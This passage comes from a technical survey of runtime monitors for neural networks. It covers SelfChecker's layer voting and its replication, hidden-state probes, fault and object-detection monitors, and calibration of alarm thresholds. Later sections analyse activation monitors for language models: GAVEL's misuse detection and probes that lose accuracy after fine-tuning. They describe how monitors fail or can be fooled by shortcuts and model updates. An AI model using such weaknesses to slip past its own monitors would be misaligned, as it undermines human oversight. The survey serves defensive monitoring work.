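| 1 | van, 0.40 | car, 0.40 |
| 2 | van, 0.35 | car, 0.35 |
| 3 | scooter, 0.45 | car, 0.45 |
| 4 | car, 0.90 | van, 0.90 |
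| 5 | car, 0.95 | van, 0.95 |
| Votes for and against "car" | 2 to 3 | 3 to 2 |
| Confidence for and against "car" | 1.85 to 1.20 | 1.20 to 1.85 |

A plain majority rejects image A and accepts image B. The weighted vote does the opposite, because the two later layers are much more confident than the three earlier ones.

Weighting only helps if the confidence values mean the same thing at every layer. If the first three layers were overconfident and gave 0.99 each time, the total against "car" for image A would rise to 2.97 and the weighted vote would reject it too. Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating each layer's confidence values on held-out images before combining them.

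SelfChecker's densities can't be used directly as weights, because their scale depends on the number of neurons and how widely the activations vary. Dividing the winning class's density by the sum over all classes gives a share between 0 and 1. In the one-neuron example, the share for "car" is 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. With hundreds of neurons, small differences add up and the share tends to be very close to 1, so a weighted vote would differ little from a plain one. Meza De la Jara and colleagues avoid density estimates by passing each hidden layer's output through the network's own final step, but the resulting confidence values would also need calibrating.

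### SelfChecker's published results

Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten combinations of network and image dataset. On average, it raised an alarm on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. The table compares it with Dissector, ConfidNet and SelfOracle. ConfidNet trains a second model to estimate the probability that the network gives to the true class, and SelfOracle looks for unusual images in driving video.

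| Monitor | Alarms on wrong predictions | Alarms on correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.6% | 2.0% |
| Dissector | 60.1% | 7.7% |
| ConfidNet | 54.3% | 4.0% |
| SelfOracle | 10.7% | 5.3% |

SelfChecker's detection rate ranged from 42% to 84%, and its false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 7.1%. Both rates were highest on CIFAR-100, where the networks were wrong about a third of the time. SelfOracle's poor result is unsurprising, since it is designed for successive video frames and was tested on unrelated photographs.

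The comparison does not include a check based on the network's final confidence. Xiao and colleagues rule it out because 75% of VGG-16's wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had a softmax confidence above 0.7. That shows the confidence is poorly calibrated, but right answers could still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

Two further tests support the layer search and the second vote. In the first, VGG-16 made 625 errors on clothing images. Without the second vote, SelfChecker caught 209 of them with 230 false alarms using all layers, 280 with 482 false alarms using randomly chosen layers, and 317 with 329 false alarms using the layers from its search. In the second test, which used ResNet-20 on the same images, adding the second vote cut false alarms from 323 to 91 and lowered the errors caught only from 402 to 376.

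The alternative answers were much less useful than the alarms. Replacing the network's answer at every alarm raised accuracy by 0.14 percentage points on average for collections with ten classes and lowered it by about 0.65 points for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, accuracy for a small network called ConvNet rose from 80.45% to 80.63%, a net gain of 18 images in 10,000. SelfChecker raised about 1,210 justified alarms and 164 false ones. Every false alarm replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so to produce that gain, the alternative must have been right in about 182 of the justified alarms, or about 15% of them. Stopping or asking for help would usually be better than switching to the alternative.

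SelfChecker took 35 milliseconds per image on average, compared with about 1 millisecond for ConfidNet. Xiao and colleagues also adapted it to two networks that steer a simulated car. A steering network outputs an angle instead of a class, so SelfChecker looked for layers with unusually low density. For one of these networks, SelfChecker detected 201 of 203 failures but raised about two false alarms for every correct alarm. It took more than 60 milliseconds, which Xiao and colleagues consider too slow for driving.

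*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, describes a successor called SelfChecker++. When an image triggers an alarm, a generative model produces a similar image that looks more like the training data, and the network classifies that image to get the alternative answer. SelfChecker++ raised alarms on 63.10% of wrong predictions and 5.77% of correct ones. Its average F1 score was 67.92%, almost the same as the 68.07% reported for SelfChecker, although the newer tests included two more combinations of network and images. The main gain was in accuracy with the alternative answers, which averaged 69.57%, compared with 51.20% for SelfChecker, on tests that also included manipulated images.

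### The 2024 replicability study

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, reran SelfChecker with its published code. The code package included only one network, ConvNet trained on CIFAR-10, so they couldn't check the averages over all ten combinations. On 10,000 test images they obtained these counts:

| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
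| Alarm | 1,251 | 239 |
| No alarm | 704 | 7,806 |

The replication on ConvNet had a detection rate of 63.99% and a false-alarm rate of 2.97%. The original figures were 61.89% and 2.04%, so the replication caught slightly more errors but raised more false alarms. The F1 scores were nearly identical, at 72.63% and 72.69%. This is good evidence that the published result for ConvNet is genuine, but it is little evidence for the other published results.

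Pinconschi and colleagues then compared SelfChecker with two other tools. DeepInfer starts from a condition that the output should meet and works backwards through the network to find conditions on the input. Prophecy trains decision trees on each layer's activations to separate correct answers from wrong ones, then takes a majority vote. Two of the study's four authors had also helped develop Prophecy. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, including the time taken to prepare the monitor and check all the test images.

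| Tool | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Correct answers accepted | Peak memory | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,244 | 711 | 207 | 7,838 | 42.9 GB | 55 min |
| DeepInfer | 3,938 | 463 | 1,492 | 4,107 | 30.6 GB | 1.4 min |
| Prophecy | 91 | 1,769 | 186 | 7,954 | 4.4 GB | 2.4 min |

SelfChecker's preparation took 32 minutes, and its memory use peaked during this step. Checking the images then used 7.7 GB of memory and took nearly 23 minutes, or about 135 milliseconds per image. Xiao and colleagues had reported 26 milliseconds for this network on a different computer.

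The error counts in the table are not comparable. The number of wrong answers depends on the network and the test images, not on the monitor, so all three rows should have the same total. Instead, they total 1,955, 4,401 and 1,860 errors. The tools must have run on different predictions or counted errors differently. SelfChecker's total matches the network's stated accuracy of 80.45%, but DeepInfer's is far off.

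A simpler explanation for Prophecy's low count is that the network made few mistakes on its training images, so the decision trees had few examples of errors to learn from. Pinconschi and colleagues partly confirmed this. With a balanced training set, Prophecy caught 1,511 errors but raised 1,423 false alarms.

DeepInfer and SelfChecker failed on unfamiliar kinds of data, while Prophecy ran on both images and tabular data without changes. DeepInfer, which was designed for tables of numbers such as bank records, stopped with an error on images. Pinconschi and colleagues got it to run by starting from an inner layer and skipping the layers it couldn't process. SelfChecker crashed on tabular data because its density estimate has to invert a covariance matrix, which is impossible if, for example, two neurons always vary together exactly. The researchers fixed this by slightly altering the matrix.

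On 29 networks for tabular data, Pinconschi and colleagues rank DeepInfer first, with an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.41, followed by SelfChecker at 0.33 and Prophecy at 0.31. This coefficient is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for random alarms. The error counts are again inconsistent. SelfChecker's results imply 538 wrong answers for each of the twelve networks trained on bank data, while the study's description of those networks lists from 189 to 538 per network. This makes the ranking unreliable, and the CIFAR-10 replication is the more useful part of the study.

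### When agreement is weak evidence

Disagreement between layers was a stronger signal than agreement in the replication. Of the 1,490 answers that triggered an alarm, 84% were wrong. Of the 8,510 that SelfChecker accepted, 92% were right, compared with 80% of all the network's answers. The error rate among accepted answers was less than half the overall rate, but 704 wrong answers still passed.

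Adding more layers to a vote helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If five layers were each wrong 20% of the time, independently, a majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But each layer works from the output of the layers before it. If an early layer discards the detail that distinguishes a van from a car, no later layer on the same path can recover it, and all of them may agree on the wrong class. In the Tiny ImageNet test by Kaya and colleagues, all seven classifiers were wrong on 25% of images. They may have chosen different wrong classes on some of these images, so a vote could still have caught some of the errors.

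The last hidden layer provides a particularly poor independent check, because the network computes its final answer directly from that layer's activations. The layer's prediction will usually agree with the output whether the answer is right or wrong.

Early layers have the opposite problem. In the same test, the first internal classifier was right on only 24% of images, while the network's final answer was right on 59%. On about 3% of images, the first classifier was right and the final answer was wrong, so both were right on about 21%. The first classifier therefore disagreed with nearly two-thirds of the network's correct answers, and its disagreement was usually no reason for alarm. Papernot and McDaniel found a similar pattern with ordinary traffic signs, whose neighbours belonged to more classes at early layers than at later ones.

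A simple vote also ignores the order of the predictions. Layers that predict van, van, car, car, car produce the same three votes for "car" and two for "van" as layers that predict car, car, car, van, van. In the first case, the network may have needed several layers to recognise the car. The second case is much stranger if the output is also "car", because the network has switched to "van" and then back again.

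Even unanimous agreement among layers can be meaningless for an unfamiliar input, because these methods always pick the nearest class. In the one-neuron example, an activation of 10 is far from every training value, but the density is still higher for vans than for cars, so the layer votes "van". SelfChecker assumes that inputs in use resemble its training and validation images, and Xiao and colleagues suggest running a separate check for unfamiliar inputs first. Engineers could also count a layer's vote only if the density is above a minimum.

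## Training a detector on the hidden layers

Engineers can also build a monitor by recording a network's activations for many inputs, labelling each input as good or bad, and training a small model to tell the two apart. This detector needs examples of what it should catch, such as wrong answers, flipped bits or eyes in a photograph, whereas a box or a distance measure needs only correctly classified training data. But the detector can recognise a failure even when every activation is within its usual range, as long as the examples included similar failures.

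### The linear probe

The simplest trained detector is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b))]

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d are the weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability of a bad case. With two neurons, weights of 1.2 and −0.8, and b = −0.5, activations of 2 and −0.5 give a total of 2.3 and a probability of 0.91.

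A typical training procedure is:

1. Collect inputs that the network did not train on, and label them y = 1 for a bad case and y = 0 for a good one. The network's own training data usually contain too few errors.
2. Run the inputs through the network and record the watched layer. Standardise each activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Adjust the weights and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. For a bad case, an estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.30. Add a penalty for large weights, so that the probe relies less on chance patterns.
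4. If bad cases are rare, give them extra weight or train on equal numbers of good and bad cases.
5. Train one probe per candidate layer and choose the best on held-out data.

*LUMOS* (2026), a study of what language models retain from their training data, trains a probe at every layer and picks the best one in this way. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses an even simpler method. It subtracts the average activations of failed attempts from those of successful ones, and gives a new attempt a higher score the further its activations lie along the resulting direction.

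### Predicting poor object detection

An object detector's output for a whole street scene is hard to label as right or wrong, because the detector may find nine cars and miss the tenth. In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (2023), Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues scored each frame by mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. Calculating mAP requires the true position of every object, which isn't available on the road, so they trained a second network to predict from the detector's activations whether a frame's mAP is below 0.5.

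The object detector, FCOS, finds vehicles and people in camera images. Yatbaz and colleagues trained it on 60% of their images, used its results on another 20% to train the monitor, and tested the monitor on the rest. The monitor was a ResNet-18 that took the activations from the last layer of FCOS's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, as input. (Their later lidar monitor worked better with a middle layer.) They also tried setting all but the largest activations to zero, keeping the top quarter for the Berkeley Deep Drive images (BDD) and the top tenth for KITTI.

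| What the monitor reads | AUROC on BDD | Errors missed on BDD | AUROC on KITTI | Errors missed on KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.779 | 24% | 0.807 | 37% |
| Largest activations only | 0.810 | 11% | 0.841 | 49% |
| Mean, maximum and standard deviation of each map | 0.795 | 48% | 0.846 | 34% |

The last row comes from an earlier study by Rahman and colleagues, who used a different object detector with the same backbone.

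Keeping only the largest activations raised AUROC by about 0.03 on both datasets, though Yatbaz and colleagues seem to have chosen how many to keep from the test results. The shares of missed errors are harder to interpret because the researchers don't report the false-alarm rates at the same settings. On BDD, keeping the top fifth instead of the top quarter raised the share of missed errors from 11% to 24%, while AUROC fell by only 0.013. Much of the difference in missed errors may therefore come from where the alarm threshold happened to fall. The KITTI percentages also fit a test set with only 98 bad frames, in which case the gap between 37% and 49% is twelve frames.

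### Recognising hardware faults

A flipped bit can leave a much clearer trace than blur or noise in the image, which shifts many activations slightly. Computers store a 32-bit activation partly as an exponent, and flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) describes one detector for both kinds of fault.

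For each watched layer, the monitor adds up the activations in every map, so a layer with 256 maps gives 256 sums. It then keeps eleven values that describe how these sums are spread: the smallest, the largest and the nine percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. It compares each value q with the lowest and highest values seen on fault-free images. If q is above the recorded minimum, the comparison uses the recorded maximum q_max:

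f = ½ [1 + tanh((q − q_max) / |q_max|)]

If the recorded maximum is 100, a value of 50 gives 0.27, 100 gives 0.5 and 300 gives 0.98. A decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no threshold comparisons, uses these results to detect faults and identify their type. Engineers can read the tree to see which comparison caused an alarm.

Geissler and colleagues created examples of failure by flipping random bits in the weights and activations of five image networks, and by adding noise or blur to the input images or lowering their contrast. They counted a fault as an error only if it changed a classifier's top answer or made an object detector report more false objects or miss more real ones. Random bit flips caused errors in only about 1% to 3% of runs, so the researchers added runs with flips in the three highest exponent bits.

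Across eight combinations of network and dataset, trees that could use every convolution layer had a precision of 96% to 98% and a detection rate of 98% to 99%. Smaller trees that used only two to four values from two or three layers still had a precision of 92% to 97% and a detection rate of at least 96%. For most networks, one of these layers had to be near the output, because the monitor can't detect a memory fault that occurs after the last layer it checks. Another layer in the first half of the network helped identify faults in the image.

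Schotschneider and colleagues warn that monitors of internal activations often need a lot of computation. The smaller trees added only 0.3% to 1.6% to the running time of the object detectors. They added more to that of the two classifiers, 10.7% for ResNet-50 and 53.8% for AlexNet.

Precision would be much lower in a car, where real memory faults are rare. The data contained about two faulty runs for every fault-free one. With that mix, a precision of 96% and a detection rate of 98% imply alarms on about 8% of fault-free runs. At that rate, nearly all alarms in a car would be false. Geissler and colleagues also report true negative rates above 99%, but they calculate these separately for each fault class, so the rates don't measure how often a fault-free run triggers any alarm.

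### Checking recognised parts against a rule

Engineers don't need to collect examples of the network's failures if they train the detector to recognise a concept people can name, such as an eye, and then use a rule to check the network's output against it. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) gives the example rule "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". If the detector recognises an eye where the network reports no object, the network may have missed a pedestrian. The rule comes from knowledge about the world, so this check does more than test whether the activations resemble those from training.

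Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid tested a similar rule, that body parts belong to a person, in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022). They trained linear probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. Each probe applies the same weights at every position in the activation maps, producing a map of values between 0 and 1 that shows where the body part seems to be. The value for "person" at each position comes from the confidence of any person box covering it.

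Suppose that at one position the probes give 0.8 for an eye, 0.3 for an arm and 0 for the other parts, while the value for "person" is 0.1. Ordinary logic would first turn these into yes or no. Fuzzy logic keeps the graded values and replaces "or" and "if … then" with formulas. One version uses

a or b = a + b − ab

if a then b = 1 − a + ab

The value for "some body part" is then 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.86. The rule "if there is a body part, there is a person" has a truth value of 1 − 0.86 + 0.086 = 0.226, and the alarm score is 1 − 0.226 = 0.774. The table compares this version with two others as the value for "person" rises.

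| Logic | a or b | If a then b | Alarm, person 0.10 | Alarm, person 0.45 | Alarm, person 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, cut-off 0.5 | ordinary "or" | ordinary "if" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ab | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Gödel | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Between 0.45 and 0.55, the yes-or-no alarm switches off completely, while the graded scores fall by no more than 0.10.

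In tests on everyday photographs with two object detectors, the graded rule's AUROC for finding positions where the detector had missed a person was 0.83 with Mask R-CNN and 0.85 with EfficientDet. For whole images, it was only 0.63 and 0.70, and yes-or-no logic did almost as well, at 0.62 and 0.68. The graded values helped more at the untuned default alarm threshold of 0.5, where they raised EfficientDet's F1 score from about 0.42 to as much as 0.59.

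The probes limited the results because they located body parts imprecisely. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the regions they marked overlapped the true body parts by between 0.14 for ankles and 0.44 for eyes. Schwalbe and colleagues also found that Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. For a rule about obstacles, reacting to a deer's eye would still be correct, but reacting to an eye on a poster would not.

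They also tested the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, to catch boxes around people who aren't there. The rule ranked boxes well, with an AUROC of 0.93 for Mask R-CNN and 0.985 for EfficientDet. But only 1.6% and 0.03% of the boxes were false, so the rule could not find most of them without raising many false alarms. Even with the best threshold, the F1 scores were 0.25 and 0.08.

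### Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The closest equivalent of a final-confidence check is to average the logarithms of the answer's token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a score of −0.34. The score depends on wording as well as content, so a correct answer with unusual phrasing may score low.

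A probe can instead read the model's hidden state, meaning the activations of one layer at one token. If it reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, it can predict an error before the model writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on trivia questions, using three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes were better at predicting whether an answer would be correct than the models' stated confidence or methods that didn't use the models' internals.

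In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Its mean AUROC was 0.881 over 50 random splits of 444 LiveCodeBench programming tasks. The hidden state had 2,560 activations, far more than the number of tasks, so a probe could fit its training labels perfectly even if they were random. For this reason, only its results on held-out tasks are informative.

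*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93 on 2,000 numeric problems, of which the model solved 1,600. The study used the same cross-validation to choose the layer and to calculate the AUROC, so this figure may be slightly too high.

A probe with an AUROC this high may still be no better than token probabilities. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares the two in Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. At the line containing the final answer, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.530 and hidden states 0.683. But token probabilities combined with features of the question reached 0.681. Adding the hidden states to that combination raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the uncertainty interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true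 gain could be zero.

The hidden states had a clearer advantage over surface features early in a response. For 412 responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features. Only 45 of these answers were wrong, so the difference is uncertain, with an interval from 0.129 to 0.365. Across questions, a language model fine-tuned to judge the visible text predicted better than the probe, so an engineer who can run a second model may not need the hidden states.

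Probes can also give better-calibrated confidence than the model's own statements. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests a forecasting model called EF-8B. When the model stated a confidence of 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. These figures compare the probe with the model's written confidence, and its advantage over token probabilities might be smaller.

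### Transfer to new tasks

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their trivia probes also worked on other collections of knowledge questions. Probes transfer much less reliably to different kinds of tasks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained to separate true from false statements about simple facts also worked on other facts, but they did much worse on most tasks that required counting facts, and on arithmetic with more than one operation. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reviews earlier work that also found good transfer between similar tasks and poor transfer between different ones.

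*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) offers a geometric explanation. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine similarity between two probes is 1 if their directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs of probes from different tasks had a similarity below 0.5, and only probes with similar directions worked well on each other's tasks. "Orthogonal" is slightly strong, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. But a probe trained on trivia is still a poor choice for monitoring arithmetic, and engineers will usually need labelled examples from each kind of task.

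### Shortcuts in the labels

A detector may also reach a high AUROC through a shortcut, because training rewards it for using anything that separates the labels, whether or not it relates to correctness. In the study of code, prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, and a hidden state can easily encode that length. A vision monitor might learn to recognise crowded streets, because object detectors make more mistakes there. It would then raise alarms on crowded frames even when the object detector had found everyone.

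Testing a suspected shortcut by itself, as the code study did with prompt length, gives the probe a baseline to beat. The study also predicted each of the 2,560 activations from prompt length with a straight-line formula, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what remained. This removes only the linear effects of length, so a probe may still be able to get information about length from an activation that is high for both very short and very long prompts.

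A probe can also infer the label from related examples in its training data. Hidden states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so a probe trained on some of them may identify the question when tested on the others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and testing each group with a probe trained on the other four.

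Grouping doesn't prevent a probe from learning which questions are hard. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* controls for difficulty by comparing passing and failing attempts at the same question, so recognising a hard question doesn't help the probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that some signal remained in a similar comparison, which is better evidence that a probe has learned something about the answer itself.

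*LUMOS* balances difficulty by pairing every question with one correct and one incorrect answer. The incorrect answer comes from the model's own output where possible, but the correct one may not. The probe could therefore learn another shortcut, which is to distinguish the model's style from that of the reference answers.

A question's difficulty can still be useful for monitoring, since rejecting answers to hard questions will remove many errors. But engineers may be able to estimate difficulty from the question's text without reading the hidden layers, and difficulty can't help them choose between two answers to the same question.

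### GAVEL and rules for language models

Rules can also reduce the effect of shortcuts. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) note in *GAVEL* that a detector trained on hate speech may flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures because it has partly learned the topic. Their system instead recognises 23 narrower features and combines them using explicit rules. For example, the rule for detecting a fake tax official requires both a threat and the topic of taxation, so it does not flag a conversation that is only about filing a tax return.

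To train the feature detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues collected short texts expressing each feature, such as threatening sentences. They asked the language model to revise each text while thinking about the feature, and recorded the output of its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. They then trained a small network to recognise the features from these recordings, using 300 examples per feature. During a conversation, GAVEL records which features have appeared so far and checks the rules after each new token. Engineers can change a rule without retraining anything, as long as it uses existing features.

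The main test covered nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. Each had 150 harmful conversations, 50 of them reserved for setting thresholds, and 500 harmless ones on closely related topics. These are the average results with the Mistral-7B model:

| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.4% |
| Classifier trained directly on activations from each kind of misuse | 0.97 | 7% |
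| Llama Guard 4, a moderation model that reads the text | 0.87 | 3% |

The direct classifier had its highest false-alarm rate, 35%, on phishing, where GAVEL's rate rounded to zero. GAVEL's rate was 8.8% on ordinary conversations from a collection called UltraChat, compared with 0.8% on another collection, DialogueSum. Rozenfeld and colleagues usually apply each rule to a whole conversation, so a long chat has more chances to contain all the features a rule requires, even in unrelated places. Checking a shorter stretch of conversation at a time might reduce these false alarms but would miss scams that develop slowly.

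GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations for all nine kinds of misuse, so GAVEL may have benefited from similarities in style between them. Two other results make it less likely that style alone explains its performance. The detector learned from English texts but caught 86% to 98% of harmful conversations in Spanish and Mandarin across four kinds of misuse. With new features and rules that an automated tool wrote, it also caught 97% of political-risk examples from an existing benchmark.

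GPT-4, when told what to look for, matched GAVEL on plain conversations. When Rozenfeld and colleagues mixed harmless chatter into the harmful content, GPT-4's detection rate fell as low as 12%, while GAVEL's stayed above 85%. Mistral-7B took 32 milliseconds per token, and GAVEL added about 0.2 milliseconds to that. GAVEL checks for prohibited behaviour but has no rule for recognising a wrong answer.

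### When the model changes

A probe's weights fit one model's activations, and companies often modify models after release. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how probes perform after such updates without retraining. The probes were for Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether a request calls for refusal. Duan trained them at six layers with five random samples of the training data, then tested them after up to twelve kinds of update.

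The updates included quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. QLoRA applies the same method to a quantised model. The 2,520 completed tests gave these results:

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes losing at least 0.05 | Probes falling below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
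| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Across all updates, 57% of them lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 8% of the refusal probes. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning specifically taught the models to remove personal information. AUROC also understated the practical loss. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

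New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. The models therefore still contained most of the information the probes needed, and the main problem was that the direction separating good cases from bad ones had changed. If an update rotates that direction by 60 degrees, the old probe measures only half of the difference between the two groups, even though they are as far apart as before.

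Duan's repair corrects for this movement without any new labels. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and calculated a transformation that maps the new activations back onto the old ones. He then applied the original probe to the transformed activations. In a further 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them by his standard. Deliberately mismatching the prompts made performance much worse, which suggests that the transformation captured a real correspondence between the models.

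A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. This standard was fairly lenient, and typical results were much better. Probes for personal information, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Engineers need to keep the old model, or at least its recorded activations, to use this method. Duan also recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning. His study covers only two fairly small models and no probes for wrong answers, which might be more or less fragile than the four he tested.

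## Setting the alarm and deciding what it does

Most monitors produce a score, such as a distance or a count of neurons out of range. Before a system can act on it, engineers have to choose a threshold and decide what happens when a score exceeds it. AUROC doesn't help them choose the threshold because it summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that any practical application needs a single threshold, but leaves open how to find a good one without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

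### From a score to a threshold

The standard procedure starts from the false-alarm rate, because engineers usually have many acceptable cases and few examples of the failures they fear. If a higher score is more suspicious, the steps are:

1. Set aside labelled inputs that neither the network nor the monitor has trained on, and score the ones that the monitor should accept. For a monitor of errors, these are the inputs that the network classifies correctly. For a monitor of unfamiliar inputs, they are all the familiar ones.
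2. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, such as 1%.
3. Sort the scores and set the threshold at the matching quantile. With 999 scores and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and any new score above it raises an alarm.
4. Count the alarms on a second set of fresh inputs. If the true rate is 1%, 5,000 acceptable inputs should give about 50 alarms, and chance will usually keep the count between 36 and 64. A count of 80 would suggest that the threshold is too low or that the two sets differ.

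A designer can't set the threshold using the inputs that the monitor was built from. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues always accepts those inputs, so they would all score zero. A nearest-neighbour monitor would match each one to its own stored copy, at a distance of zero. Even training images that the monitor hasn't used are a poor choice, because the network has adjusted its weights to fit them and may respond to them more typically than to new images.

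### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration expresses the same procedure as a p-value, which gives the false-alarm rate a mathematical guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new score with n held-out scores, called the calibration set:

p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

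The monitor raises an alarm if a new score's p-value is at most the chosen false-alarm rate. For example, if nine of 999 calibration scores match or exceed the new score, its p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. Papernot and McDaniel calculate credibility from nearest neighbours in much the same way.

The guarantee assumes that new acceptable inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks in the combined list, so it is in the top ten 1% of the time, whatever the distribution. A threshold calibrated on summer driving has no such guarantee in snow. Successive video frames aren't independent either, so 999 frames from one drive give a much less reliable threshold than 999 separate scenes.

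Even when the assumption holds, the 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that a team has only one calibration set, which may be unlucky. With 999 scores, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and it exceeds 1% for nearly half of all possible sets.

A stricter threshold allows for an unlucky sample of scores. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to search for a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a chosen probability. With 999 scores, a target of 1% and a probability of at least 90%, the threshold moves from the tenth-highest score to the sixth-highest. The average false-alarm rate drops to 0.6%, but the monitor will probably miss a few more failures.

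None of these methods guarantees a detection rate, because a guarantee would require knowing in advance what kinds of unfamiliar input could occur (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022, *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). For the same reason, a high p-value isn't evidence that an answer is right.

### Thresholds for unforeseen threats

Engineers with examples of failures can look for a threshold that balances detections against false alarms, but the system may later meet different kinds of failure. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this matters. They combined three image collections, two networks and four scoring methods (final confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and boxes) into 24 monitors. Each monitor had to catch the network's wrong answers under nine threats: three sets of unfamiliar classes,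 three changes to the image (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three kinds of deliberate attack.

For each threat, Dang and colleagues set the threshold using four sets of data: familiar images alone, familiar images with examples of that threat, familiar images with examples of the eight other threats, and all of these together. They then tested the threshold on separate images, made up of half the familiar collection and half the examples of the threat.

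They chose the threshold that gave the best value of either F1 or the geometric mean

G = √[D × (1 − F)]

where D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. At first, F1 led to thresholds that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 trials, because the data were badly unbalanced. If 80% of the answers are wrong, for example, rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.89. Dang and colleagues therefore repeated examples from the smaller group before using F1.

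Thresholds set with examples of the actual threat worked best. Without such examples, it was best to use familiar images alone and maximise the geometric mean. Adding examples of the other eight threats didn't help. Once those were in the data, adding the actual threat made no significant difference, probably because its examples were a small share of the total.

The analysis ranks the options over 216 combinations of monitor and threat, so it doesn't show how much performance typically falls when a threat is unforeseen. Dang and colleagues give full figures for one case, in which a Mahalanobis monitor on CIFAR-10 faces FGSM, an attack that changes every pixel slightly to mislead the network. The monitor's AUROC was 0.848 throughout.

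| Data used to set the threshold | Detection rate, using G | False-alarm rate, using G | Detection rate, using F1 | False-alarm rate, using F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 90.9% | 31.9% | 97.1% | 45.1% |
| Familiar images and FGSM | 87.9% | 28.7% | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Familiar images and eight other threats | 61.3% | 15.7% | 93.7% | 35.1% |

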